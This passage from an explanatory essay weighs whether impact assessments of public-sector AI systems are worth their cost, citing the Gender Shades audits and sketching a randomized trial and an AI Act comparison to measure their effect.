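Suppose the team could foresee the fault in 60 per cent of cases, would investigate it properly in half of those, and would get it fixed in half of the cases it investigated. The chance of getting the fault fixed would be 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15 per cent, so the assessment would just break even. These numbers are invented, and changing any one of them could reverse the conclusion.

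The calculation also ignores that the council pays for the assessment while applicants suffer the harm, and many people would object to putting a price on a night spent outdoors. If the model does find urgent cases faster, a two-month assessment also makes some families wait longer than necessary. But stopping a bad project early saves money. An assessment that had ended Amsterdam's project at the outset would have saved the city most of what it spent.

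The complaint that assessments take too much work is strongest for systems that can do little damage. When a model's mistakes could cost someone their rent money, preventing even a few of them could justify weeks of work.

### How to measure the effect

The Gender Shades project, led by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, showed that several companies' facial recognition software was least accurate for women with dark skin. A year later, she and Inioluwa Deborah Raji compared those companies' products with others that the project hadn't tested. Metcalf and colleagues report that the previously tested products were significantly less biased. This suggests that public testing made companies improve, although the researchers hadn't assigned companies to the two groups at random. The study also covered only outside audits of finished products, so it can't show what companies achieve by assessing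 their own systems in advance.

To test this directly, researchers would recruit public bodies that were planning similar systems and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups would do any assessments the law required, and one would also do a fuller assessment with a trained facilitator and a paid panel of affected people. Every team would give the researchers its design plan before learning its group, so that early changes could be detected. Reviewers who didn't know which group each team was in would compare those plans with the finished systems.

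The researchers would then follow the people affected for at least a year. They should count wrong decisions, record how long each took to correct and what the person lost as a result, and look for people who stopped applying. Counting completed forms and safeguards wouldn't be enough, because an organisation can have plenty of both and still harm people. The researchers should also record staff hours and delays to address the complaint about cost.

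The trial would have to be large. If 20 per cent of ordinary systems had a serious fault and the fuller assessment halved that share, the researchers would need about 200 systems in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They might need fewer systems if they counted wrong decisions within each one.

The AI Act will make it easier to study this question, because from December 2027 a public university that starts using AI to screen job applications will need a FRIA and most private companies won't. Researchers could compare how the hiring of disabled people, for example, changes at public and private employers once they adopt the software. Public employers have other duties that private ones don't, so a difference wouldn't prove that the FRIA caused it.

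Either study would need to include projects that organisations abandoned. If a council decides not to build a harmful model because of an assessment, there will be no wrong decisions to count, so a study of only finished systems would leave out the assessments that worked best.
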